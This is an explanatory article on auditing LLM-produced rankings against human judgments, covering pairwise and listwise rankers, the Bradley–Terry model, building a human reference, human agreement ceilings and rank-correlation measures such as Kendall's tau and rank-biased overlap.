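# Detecting when a model-produced ranking diverges systematically from human rankings

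## What a ranking audit compares

A ranking audit checks whether an AI model ranks a set of things in the same order people would. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, now rank search results, student essays, research proposals and other chatbots. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that the Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses LLMs to pick out weak grant proposals for a quick human check. Much of the appeal is the low cost. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* that one human review of a proposal costs about $55, while one model comparison of two proposals costs about half a cent.

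A ranking audit compares a *model ranker* with a *human reference*. The model ranker is the whole AI system that produces the order. It includes a *judge*, the model that gives individual verdicts, such as a score of 4 for an essay or a preference for one proposal over another. The human reference is the set of human judgments used as a check, which are usually few and noisy. The audit finds where the model and people disagree, but people can be wrong too, so a disagreement does not by itself show who is right.

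### Items and systems

Sometimes the model reads the items it ranks. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had small language models compare 200 student essays in pairs. Ding and colleagues did the same with proposals for experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which gets more requests for neutron beam time than it can grant.

In other cases, the judge reads texts, and its verdicts are used to rank the systems that wrote them. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user sees two anonymous chatbots answer the same request and votes for the better answer. Five judges voted again on every battle, and Han and Kim built rankings of nine chatbots from those verdicts.

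A chatbot's position in a ranking rests on hundreds of answers, so a judge's errors on individual answers can cancel out. A proposal is a single text, so any error the judge makes about it carries into every comparison. Ranking systems has a different problem. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, argue that tests on single answers, which ignore who wrote them, can miss a judge's bias for or against particular systems.

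An auditor can therefore measure agreement at two levels. Agreement at the *verdict level* means that the judge picks the same winner as the voter in a single battle. Agreement at the *system level* means that the judge's verdicts, taken together, produce the same ranking as the voters' do. The term "system level" applies even when the ranked items are essays or proposals.

A judge can often disagree with people on individual votes and still rank the chatbots much as they do. In Han and Kim's data, the median judge agreed only weakly with the human votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet two of the five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots the way people did. GPT-6 Luna matched the human order on 21 pairs, not far above the 18 expected by chance.

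Judges that agree with humans equally often on single comparisons can still produce rankings of different quality. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all picked the human winner in exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they got wrong. Judges whose mistakes fell on pairs of clearly unequal quality produced much worse rankings than judges whose mistakes were spread evenly. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that real judges that do well on single comparisons do not always produce good rankings either.

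### From judgments to an order

A *pointwise* ranker asks the judge to score each item on its own and then sorts the scores. This needs only one call per item but produces many ties. In an experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt got identical scores. Averaging several scores per item helps break ties. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), Thelwall, Pride and colleagues had open models score each UK grant application up to ten times with slightly different wording, so that an application with four 4s and one 5 gets a 4.2 and ranks above one with five 4s.

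A *pairwise* ranker shows the judge two items and asks which is better. The judge almost always picks a winner, even where the scores tie. Some judges favor whichever text comes first, so careful set-ups ask twice with the order swapped. Han and Kim counted a win only if the same chatbot won both times, and a tie otherwise. Comparing every pair takes many calls, since N items make N(N−1)/2 pairs. A sorting algorithm can need only roughly N log N comparisons, as *BlitzRank* (2026) describes. For 400 items, that means a few thousand comparisons instead of tens of thousands, but each item's position then depends on far fewer verdicts.

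A *listwise* ranker puts many items into one prompt and asks the model to return them in order. One sorted list of 20 gives the order of 190 pairs, and *ListK* (2026) favours the method for that efficiency. Models handle very long lists badly, so rankers often use a sliding window. They sort the bottom 20 items, move the window up ten places and sort again, repeating this so that strong items move toward the top. In the *setwise* variant, the model only picks the best item in each small group, and a sorting algorithm builds the order from those choices.

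These choices change the ranking even when the model stays the same. In *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) had the older model GPT-4o-mini reorder 100 search results per query. On one web-search benchmark, the model scored 0.748 on a standard measure of top-ten quality when it graded each passage from 0 to 3, but only 0.518 when asked for the single most relevant passage in the full list. The second score was barely above the 0.497 of the keyword search that supplied the results. An audit result therefore applies to the model together with its prompt and ranking procedure, and a change of procedure requires a new audit.

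### The Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise verdicts rarely fall into a neat order by themselves. A may beat B on one run and lose on the next, and some items never meet. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item i a strength θᵢ and sets the chance of winning by the difference in strengths:

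P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If proposal A has a strength of 1.5 and proposal B a strength of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73. B should then win about 27 comparisons in 100. The stronger item wins 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 95% when it is 3. A verdict against the stronger item is therefore strong evidence of a bad judge only when the gap is large.

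To fit the model, a program looks for the strengths at which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding 10 to every strength doesn't change the fit. In their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that the comparisons must also connect all the items, directly or through chains of other items, which can be a problem when comparisons are scarce. If nobody compares any item in one group with any item in another, the data cannot show how the two groups stand relative to each other.

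The model also assumes one underlying order. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of strengths fits all three. Such cycles may be rare in practice, at least for school texts, where Brocai and Becker found essentially none with any of six judges. *BlitzRank* puts items in a cycle on the same tier. Another option is to count wins, which gives the same order as Bradley–Terry when every item meets every other equally often.

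### Random and systematic disagreement

Some disagreement between a judge and people is random. The judge might answer differently on a second run, and another reader might have voted the other way. This *random disagreement* has no consistent direction. *Systematic divergence* follows a pattern, as when a judge consistently ranks long proposals higher than people do. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that over repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner".

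Suppose people would prefer proposal A to proposal B 60% of the time, while the judge prefers A only 45% of the time. If n independent verdicts from the judge serve as an estimate of the human figure, the expected squared error is

(0.45 − 0.60)² + (0.45 × 0.55) / n

The second term, the noise, is about 0.01 with 25 verdicts and 0.0001 with 2,500. The first term is 0.0225 however many verdicts there are. More verdicts bring the average closer to 45%, so the ranking ends up placing the wrong winner first with high confidence. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about win rates. Enough model verdicts give a precise estimate of the model's preferences, but that estimate is informative about people's preferences only to the extent that the two match.

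Han and Kim used real votes on 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human favourite to measure how many verdicts each judge needed to identify that favourite reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, whereas the human votes needed 50 or more on eight. Luna did not reliably identify the favourite on 16 pairs with any number of verdicts up to 100. On some of those, its win rate may just be close to one half, in which case a larger sample would help. On the rest, Luna prefers the chatbot that humans liked less, and more verdicts would not correct that.

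Asking the same judge the same question again helps even less. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two older small models departed from their own majority verdict about 14% of the time on closely matched answers, and that it took 11 repeats on average to establish the majority. The judges in Han and Kim's study were more consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row in 81 to 100% of battles. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) polled a small Qwen model one, three and five times on deliberately tricky pairs. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 47.5% to 48.2%, because it mostly made the same mistakes each time.

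Using different judges helps more, though less than their number suggests. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the effect of each judge's own bias shrinks only as more judges are added, and that a bias they all share remains. Shared biases seem to be large. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of ten judges at 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). Among highly accurate frontier judges, the correlation was 0.56. Finding a bias that all the judges share requires human judgments.

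### When a biased judge still ranks perfectly

Not every systematic error matters to a ranking. Take three imaginary proposals that human reviewers score 5, 4 and 2 out of 6:

| Proposal | Human reviewers | Harsh judge | Lenient judge | Uneven judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, A, C |

The harsh judge subtracts a point from every human score, and the lenient judge compresses all three scores into the top of the scale. Both rank the proposals in the same order as the humans, as would any judge whose scores rise whenever the human scores do. The uneven judge also subtracts a point from every score but adds 1.5 to B's, perhaps for polished prose. Its scores are closer to the human scores on average than the other judges' are, but it is the only judge that gets the order wrong.

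Model judges often make scoring errors that leave the ranking unchanged. Zhu and colleagues had five models score five chatbots on MindEval, a test of mental health support. One judge gave the weakest chatbot 3.38 out of 5 and another gave it 1.69, yet four of the five judges produced the same order. Their agreement doesn't show that people would rank the chatbots the same way. On the UK grant applications, the model Gemma 3 27B gave higher scores than the reviewers and, in the first funding call, spread them only about a third as widely. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared ranks instead of scores. The average rank correlation with the reviewers' mean score was 0.26, and no rescaling could have raised it. Individual reviewers also agreed little with one another, with a correlation of 0.24.

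The harmful biases are those that depend on a feature only some of the items have. In Han and Kim's study, for example, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite all favoured chatbots from their own provider more than human voters did.

### An invented example: 400 proposals

A hypothetical research funder has 400 proposals and money for 40. A model has ranked them all. Some applicants used AI to help draft their proposals, and the staff worry that the model favours that kind of writing. They can afford 300 human comparisons, where an expert reads two proposals and picks the stronger one.

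The 400 proposals form 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 possible pairs. The model could judge all of them for about $370 at the price Ding and colleagues paid, if the proposals are as short as theirs. The experts' 300 comparisons can cover fewer than four pairs in a thousand. That is too few for even a rough ranking of their own, because connecting 400 proposals takes at least 399 comparisons, and 300 would leave at least 100 groups that can't be ordered against each other. The experts' comparisons therefore have to be used to check the model's order, and the best way to use them depends on what the funder wants to decide.

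If the funder wants to use the whole order, perhaps to tell every applicant their rank, then all 79,800 pairs matter. If it only wants to pick the right 40 proposals, most pairs are irrelevant, since swapping 3rd and 30th place changes nobody's funding. The 14,400 pairs that matter in that case compare a funded proposal with a rejected one, and the most important are those near the funding cutoff.

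Sometimes the decision depends on one close pair, such as 40th against 41st. If their strengths differ by 0.2, experts would pick the better one 55% of the time, and just reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would take about 385 comparisons, more than the whole budget. It may be wiser to call such a pair a tie. Some funding schemes already draw lots among proposals that pass a quality bar.

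The funder may also want to check for serious individual errors, such as a superb proposal ranked near the bottom because software garbled its text. Such an error barely changes measures of overall agreement. Kendall's tau, for example, is the share of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. If the 5th of 400 proposals drops to 395th in an otherwise perfect ranking, tau falls only from 1 to 0.99. Random spot checks are not much better. If four of the 400 proposals are that far out of place, a random sample of 30 will include none of them 73% of the time.

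## Building the human reference

Before the funder's experts compare any proposals, someone has to decide which experts to ask, what to ask them and how many should read the same pair. These choices determine what counts as agreeing with people in the audit. They also limit how high a model ranker can score, because no ranker can fully agree with experts who disagree with each other.

### Whose judgment counts

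The human reference should come from the people whose judgment the model ranking will replace, or whose preferences it has to match. A company that wants users to like its chatbot needs users' votes. If a funder has always relied on scientists to judge proposals, the reference rankings should come from scientists, since a lay reader may prefer a clearly written proposal for a bad experiment.

Different groups of people produce somewhat different rankings. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) uses texts that crowdworkers had compared in pairs and experts had scored one by one. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.85 for negativity in American campaign ads and 0.77 for fear in survey answers about immigration. Some of the disagreement may come from the difference in method.

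The wording of the question matters too. The instructions for the immigration answers limit the judgment to fear, anxiety or worry, and exclude dislike and blame. For the ads, coders are told to choose the one that other coders would recognize as the most negative. Asking coders to predict the consensus probably produces more agreement than asking for their own opinions.

The funder should ask the experts which proposal is stronger under the published criteria and give them the original documents. If they read the same extracted text as the model, a proposal garbled during extraction will look just as bad to them, and the audit will miss the error.

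### Pairs, scores or short lists

People are usually more consistent when they compare two items than when they score one, because they don't have to agree on what a 4 means. No More Marking, a British company, has teachers compare school essays in pairs for this reason. The advantage doesn't seem to extend to models. When Licht and colleagues gave models five worked examples and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, direct scoring did at least as well as pairwise comparison on all three datasets. The model can therefore score while the people compare, and the auditor can use the model's scores to predict the winner of each pair.

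A full human ranking takes far more comparisons than the funder can afford. The three datasets contain 334, 935 and 3,499 texts, and annotators compared each text about 38, 20 and 22 times on average.

Ranking a short list takes people less reading than judging each pair separately, just as it takes fewer calls to a model. An expert who ranks five proposals produces ten pairwise comparisons, but these are not independent. If the expert misunderstands one proposal, up to four of the comparisons can be wrong, so an auditor who treats all ten as independent will report too small a margin of error.

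Scores are practical because many organisations already have them from ordinary reviewing. But a 4 from a strict reviewer may indicate a better item than a 5 from a generous one, so it is safer to compare only items that the same reviewer scored and to count the higher-scored item in each pair as the winner.

### Blinding, order and ties

Experts should not see the model's ranking, because they may defer to it or set out to correct it. Licht and colleagues had people re-judge pairs on which the model and the original annotators disagreed. They hid which order came from which source, shuffled the pairs, and matched the two texts in each pair for length so that length could not sway the choice.

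Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) faced a harder version of the problem in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, because the judgments they wanted to repeat were already public. Their annotators re-judged search results from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running programme for testing search systems. The annotators knew that earlier judgments existed but did not see them. They could look up unfamiliar topics only in a separate search engine, where they were unlikely to find the earlier judgments.

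The order in which people see the pairs should also be random. People's standards drift over a long session, and if the top-ranked proposals all come first, fatigue will look like a difference between the top and the bottom of the ranking. Each proposal should also appear first in about half of its pairs.

The auditor needs a rule for ties before the judging starts. In the re-judging exercise, a majority vote of four annotators produced no winner on 18 of 60 pairs. Forcing a choice would have made many of those judgments arbitrary and hidden how close the pairs were. But a tie option lets a tired expert avoid hard choices, and a model that always picks a winner can never match a tie. One workable compromise is to require a choice but let the expert mark it as nearly even. The auditor can then calculate agreement with and without the marked pairs.

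### One label or several

The funder could have one expert read each of 300 pairs, or have three experts read each of 100 pairs and take the majority vote. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that single labels are better for one purpose, finding out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate. A model ranker acts as a binary classifier when it predicts the winner of a pair, so the result applies to a funder choosing between two models or two prompts.

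Suppose each expert picks the right winner 75% of the time, so that a majority of three is right 84% of the time. Labels with accuracy q multiply the better classifier's measured lead by 2q − 1, so voting raises the measured lead from 0.50 to 0.69 of its true size, a gain of 1.375 times. Spending the same money on three times as many pairs, with one label each, cuts the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. If q is a single expert's accuracy, the gain from voting with three labels is 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5, so the extra pairs are always worth more.

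The full proof covers any odd number of labels per item, given a large enough budget. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, including small budgets, and single labels always came out ahead. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The items are a random sample, and annotators label them independently.
- On every item, an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong.
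- Unlabelled items cost next to nothing.
- Labels are at least as accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right as on those that only the worse one gets right.
- The accuracy of labels does not vary much more from item to item among those that only the worse classifier gets right.

The funder easily meets the third assumption because it already has the proposals. The fourth is the main concern. If the experts overrate polished prose and one of the two models does too, the experts' mistakes will favour that model. Adding more pairs with single labels would then make choosing the wrong model more certain. A majority vote helps if this bias only sometimes changes an expert's choice, but not if most experts make the same mistake on the same pair.

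Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for auditors who want to know a classifier's exact accuracy, not just which of two classifiers is better. Single labels make a good ranker look worse than it is, and correcting for that requires an estimate of how noisy the labels are. Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels on a small sample. The alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model can replace human annotators, also requires repeated labels. The funder might have two experts read 50 of its pairs and one expert read another 200, which uses all 300 comparisons and covers 250 pairs.

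Several labels per item are also necessary when the auditor wants to know how divided people are, and a panel of models is a poor substitute. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, that already had 100 human answers each. They then measured how far the split among the models was from the split among the people. Between 2.3 and 3.75 random human answers per question, depending on the task, would have come equally close. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, since even an unlimited number is projected to match only 2.4 to 4.0 human answers.

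Too few human labels can also make the models look more alike than they are. Li and colleagues used a second measure, which expresses the variety in the models' errors as a number of independent people. With all 100 human answers as the reference, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 people on one task and about 6.5 on the other two. With five answers per question, the figures fell to about 3.4 and 4.3. An error in the reference shifts every model's measured error in the same direction, so the models appear to share mistakes that are actually in the reference.

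### The human ceiling

Suppose each pair has a consensus answer, meaning the one most experts would give, and each expert matches it with chance q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both match the consensus or both miss it, so their rate of agreement A is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts who read the same pair agree 82% of the time, then q, the chance that an expert gives the consensus answer, is 0.90, because 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. In general, q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, where A is the agreement rate. A ranker that always gave the consensus answer would therefore agree with a single expert 90% of the time. This is the *human ceiling*, the highest agreement any ranker could reach with the human reference.

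A model can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with one another and still make mistakes. If a ranker matches the consensus with chance a, and its errors are independent of the expert's, it should agree with one expert at a rate of

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.90, an observed agreement of 85% implies that the ranker matches the consensus on about 94% of pairs, which is very good but still leaves about one pair in 16 wrong.

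The ceiling is an estimate. With only 50 pairs read twice, an agreement rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 83% to 96%.

Correlations have a similar limit. If each human score is a true value plus random error, *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true values. Two equally reliable sets of scores with independent errors correlate at exactly their reliability. A perfect ranker has no error of its own, so it correlates with either set at the square root of the reliability. A reliability of 0.70 therefore caps the correlation at about 0.84. The rule is exact for ordinary correlations and a good approximation for rank correlations.

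The cap explains how a model can seem to outdo people. On the campaign ads, Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the models Licht and colleagues tested, correlated at 0.91 with the crowdworkers' order and 0.90 with the experts' scores, although the two human orders correlated at only 0.85 with each other. If both human orders are equally reliable, a perfect ranker would correlate with each at √0.85, or 0.92.

The same arithmetic applies to the UK grant applications that Thelwall and colleagues studied, where reviewers correlated with each other at 0.24. A perfect ranker would correlate at only 0.49 with a single reviewer. Averaging k reviewers raises the reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so the mean of three reviewers would have a reliability of 0.49, which caps a ranker's correlation with that mean at 0.70. The model's correlation of 0.26 with the mean score looks better against 0.70 than against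 1, but it is still low.

These formulas can mislead in two ways. First, they treat every pair as equally hard. Suppose instead that every expert gives the consensus answer on 64% of the pairs and flips a coin on the other 36%. Two experts still agree 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%), but 82% is also the ceiling, because no ranker can predict a coin flip. Real pairs fall somewhere between these two cases, so an agreement rate of 82% between people only shows that the ceiling is between 82% and 90%.

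Independence also fails when experts make the same mistakes. If polished prose impresses most of them, they will agree often and the formula will give a high q, but that q will measure how well each expert matches a biased consensus. A ranker with the same bias could then reach the ceiling, and one that ignored polish would score below it. Letting experts discuss the pairs before voting causes a similar problem, because their votes no longer show how often two people would agree on their own.

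### Swapping the assessors

Some of the oldest evidence on how much human disagreement matters comes from TREC, which is run by NIST, the US standards agency. For 48 search topics from the fourth TREC conference, in the 1990s, NIST collected three independent sets of judgments about which documents were relevant. Two assessors typically agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Voorhees ranked the competing search systems repeatedly with different combinations of these judgments, and the order hardly changed. NIST's summary of the results, *Consistency*, gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, which means that two such rankings order about 3% of the pairs of systems differently.

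Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (2000), found the same stability for question-answering systems. They also had the assessors' disagreements adjudicated to produce a single set of judgments. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average tau of 0.963 between rankings that each used one assessor per question, and 0.956 between those rankings and the adjudicated one. Adjudication therefore changed the ranking only slightly more than switching assessors did.

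Parry and colleagues repeated the exercise on a collection from 2019, which has short passages, four grades of relevance and no description of what the searcher wanted. Assessors agreed even less on single passages, with an overlap of 0.15 compared with 0.30 to 0.49 in three older studies. The system rankings under the old and new judgments still had a tau of 0.897. But some systems dropped sharply under the new judgments, especially closed LLMs and smaller models trained to imitate them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions.

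They also scored their human annotators as if they were search systems, and put a reasonable upper limit at about 0.81 on nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results on a scale from 0 to 1. The best systems had already reached 0.78 to 0.80. A system that captured the annotators' consensus could score higher than any single annotator, so a score above 0.81 would be a reason to suspect overfitting but wouldn't prove it.

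The funder can't count on the same stability, because it is ranking single proposals and not systems whose scores average over dozens of topics.

### When the reference is wrong

When a model and a human label disagree, the human label is sometimes the wrong one. Licht and colleagues looked for such cases among the immigration answers, where the question was which answer was more fearful. In one pair, the ranking from the original human comparisons put a demand to keep English as the country's main language above a statement that began with a fear of who might cross the border. The model ranked the statement about the border as more fearful.

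They selected 60 of the most extreme disagreements of this kind, and four people judged them without knowing which order came from the model. The majority sided with the model on 41 pairs and with the original human scores on one, and chose neither on 18. Two of the four judges were study authors, and agreement among the four was modest (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, a split of 41 to 1 is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that when this model and these human scores conflicted strongly, the human scores were usually wrong. The result provides little evidence about milder conflicts, and none about the pairs on which the model and the scores agreed.

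Label errors also turn up in data that developers use to train and test chatbots. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic of human choices between two chatbot responses. They used a language model to flag pairs whose recorded choice seemed unlikely, either by itself or compared with the choices in similar conversations. An AI arbitrator then checked the flagged labels and a random sample. It found fault with 31.5% of the flagged labels and 18.4% of the random ones in the test set, and with 32.4% and 14.9% in the training set. The errors included cases where the human rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

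All the evidence that these labels are wrong comes from AI models, because nobody collected new human judgments. The first arbitrator confirmed 191 errors in the test set. When Song and colleagues added two arbitrators from other companies, all three agreed on only 48% of the pairs and unanimously confirmed only 38 errors. Three chatbots also rejected the human label on 73 to 83% of the 191, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbots may share the first arbitrator's preferences. An audit can use an AI arbitrator to flag suspicious labels, but people should make the final decision. Otherwise, the biases that the audit is meant to detect will end up in its reference.

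Even with human arbitrators, re-checking only the disputed pairs flatters the model. Take 1,000 pairs on which the human label is right 90% of the time and the judge 85% of the time, with independent errors:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human label right | 765 | 135 |
| Human label wrong | 85 | 15 |

The judge agrees with the human label on 780 pairs, or 78%. The auditor sends the 220 disputed pairs to a perfect arbitrator, who corrects the 85 wrong human labels. The judge's score rises to 86.5%, which is higher than its true accuracy of 85%. The difference comes from the 15 pairs on which the human and the judge made the same mistake, which nobody re-checked because they weren't disputed.

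The distortion grows when people and the judge share a bias. If both are wrong on the same 60 pairs instead of 15, and their overall accuracy is unchanged, the judge's score after re-checking is 91%. A careless arbitrator adds to the distortion. Every disputed pair initially counts against the judge, so any change of label, right or wrong, raises the judge's score.

The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreed pairs, mixed in with the disputed ones so that the arbitrators can't tell them apart. In the first example, a sample of 200 agreed pairs would contain about four shared errors, which implies about 15 among all 780. This requires extra comparisons, which the funder would have to set aside in advance.

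A cheaper option is to keep the labels as they are and correct for their noise with the ceiling formula. In the first example, 78% agreement and q = 0.90 give a = 0.85, which is the judge's true accuracy. But the formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the human labels. In the second example, the judge and the human labels agree on 87% of the pairs, so the formula gives an accuracy of 96%, although the judge's true accuracy is still 85%.

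## Measuring overall agreement between two rankings

Once an auditor has a human reference, they measure how closely the model's ranking matches it. Most audits report a single number, which depends not only on the judge but also on the formula, the length of the list and how far apart the items are in quality.

### Four measures of agreement

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings pair by pair. If they order C pairs the same way and D pairs in opposite ways, then for n items without ties

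τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for a random order. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.80 means that one pair in ten is reversed.

Judges that give scores produce many ties, and the usual correction is *tau-b*:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the total number of pairs, T₁ is the number tied in the model's ranking, and T₂ is the number tied in the human ranking. Suppose a judge correctly sorts ten proposals into five good ones and five weak ones but doesn't rank them within either group. The judge has 25 pairs in the right order, none reversed and 20 tied. Dividing 25 by all 45 pairs gives 0.56, while tau-b gives 0.75.

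*Spearman's rho* uses the distance d between each item's positions in the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho equals the ordinary linear correlation between the ranks, as *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) notes. Because the formula squares the distance between each item's two ranks, one item that moves a long way lowers rho more than several items that each move a little.

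Tau and rho give errors at the top of a list the same weight as errors at the bottom. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson introduced *average-precision correlation* (AP correlation) to give the top more weight. For each position i in the model's ranking, from the second down, C(i) is the number of items above it that people also place above it. Then

τ_AP = (2 / (n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

A single wrong item changes the fraction from 1 to 0 at second place, but lowers it by only a ninth at tenth place.

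*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) compares the top item in each list, then the top two, the top three and so on. If A_d is the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) A_d

where the sum runs over all depths d. The auditor chooses p, a number between 0 and 1, to match how far down the list people look. A reader who moves on to the next item with probability p reads 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is about three when p is 0.7 and 40 when p is 0.975. RBO runs from 0 to 1, and it also works for lists that contain different items, such as the first pages of two search engines.

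The table shows how each measure changes when a ten-item ranking departs from the human order in four ways. For RBO, p is 0.7.

| Change | Tau | Rho | AP correlation | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two items swapped | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.778 | 0.700 |
| Bottom two items swapped | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| Items swapped in all five neighbouring pairs | 0.778 | 0.939 | 0.603 | 0.630 |
| Best item dropped to sixth | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.506 |

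The last two changes each reverse five pairs, so tau can't tell them apart. Rho is lower when one item drops five places.

For a ranking of ten items, AP correlation is 0.778 whether the best item drops to second place or to sixth, because in both cases every item above it belongs below it. The value also depends on which ranking serves as the reference. Those figures use the human ranking, but with the model's ranking as the reference, the drop to sixth place gives 0.493. An audit should therefore state which ranking was the reference, or report the average of the two values.

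### Short lists and margins of error

Tau is a coarse measure for short lists. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 2/36, or 0.056. The two best judges in Han and Kim's study had a tau of 0.889 and the next two had 0.667, a difference of four pairs. A random order of nine items has a tau of 0.44 or more about 6% of the time. With 400 proposals, one reversed pair changes tau by only 0.000025.

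The *bootstrap* is a common way to put a margin of error on any of these measures. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It then rebuilds both rankings from the new sample and recalculates the correlation. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

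The auditor should resample whatever would change if someone repeated the audit. For search engines, that usually means the queries, with each query's human and model labels kept together. For chatbots, it means the prompts or battles. The ranked systems normally stay fixed because the audit is about those particular systems.

Resampling also needs to keep related items together. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) studied ratings of 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Narayanan resampled whole articles because summaries of the same article are not independent: an unusual article can affect the ratings of all 16. Treating the summaries as 1,600 separate cases could have made the interval too narrow.

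Even a correct interval applies only to the people who gave the ratings. In the same data, one judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of three experts, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they weren't answering at random. Resampling within the expert ratings would not have revealed this difference. An auditor who wants the interval to account for the choice of raters has to resample the raters too, which requires more than a handful of them.

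An audit of one model ranker keeps its judge fixed, but a claim about LLM judges in general requires a sample of judges. An interval calculated only from a judge's own verdicts does not account for the judge's bias, and *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting such intervals as if the judge were perfectly accurate.

The funder can estimate tau without a full human ranking. Suppose it picks 300 of the 79,800 pairs at random and the experts agree with the model's order on 210 of them, or 70%. The estimated tau is then 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The margin of error on the agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, so tau is probably between 0.30 and 0.50. If ten experts made 30 comparisons each, the funder should calculate the margin of error by resampling experts rather than individual comparisons, because one unusual expert affects 30 results. The human ceiling applies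 here too, so 0.40 understates the model's agreement with the experts' consensus.

### Why weak items raise the correlation

Suppose a judge cannot tell ten strong chatbots apart and orders them at random, but always ranks them above the weak chatbots and puts the weak ones in the right order. Tau averages 0.76 when the list includes ten weak chatbots and 0.94 when it includes 30. The longer list produces a higher tau because it contains many more easy pairs, even though the judge still orders the strong chatbots at random.

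*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns about this effect in tests of search engines, where adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. The effect is especially a problem for developers, who typically want to know whether a new version of a model is slightly better than the last. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that the usual tests of LLM judges are very different from that task, so they test judges on pairs of systems that are closer in capability.

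Near-duplicate systems can instead lower tau. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of LLM relevance labels for documents in Brazilian Portuguese, ranks 15 search systems, eight of which are variants of the same keyword method, BM25. Of the 105 pairs of systems, 28 compare two BM25 variants. If those variants perform almost equally, even a good judge will put many of those 28 pairs in the wrong order, which reduces tau.

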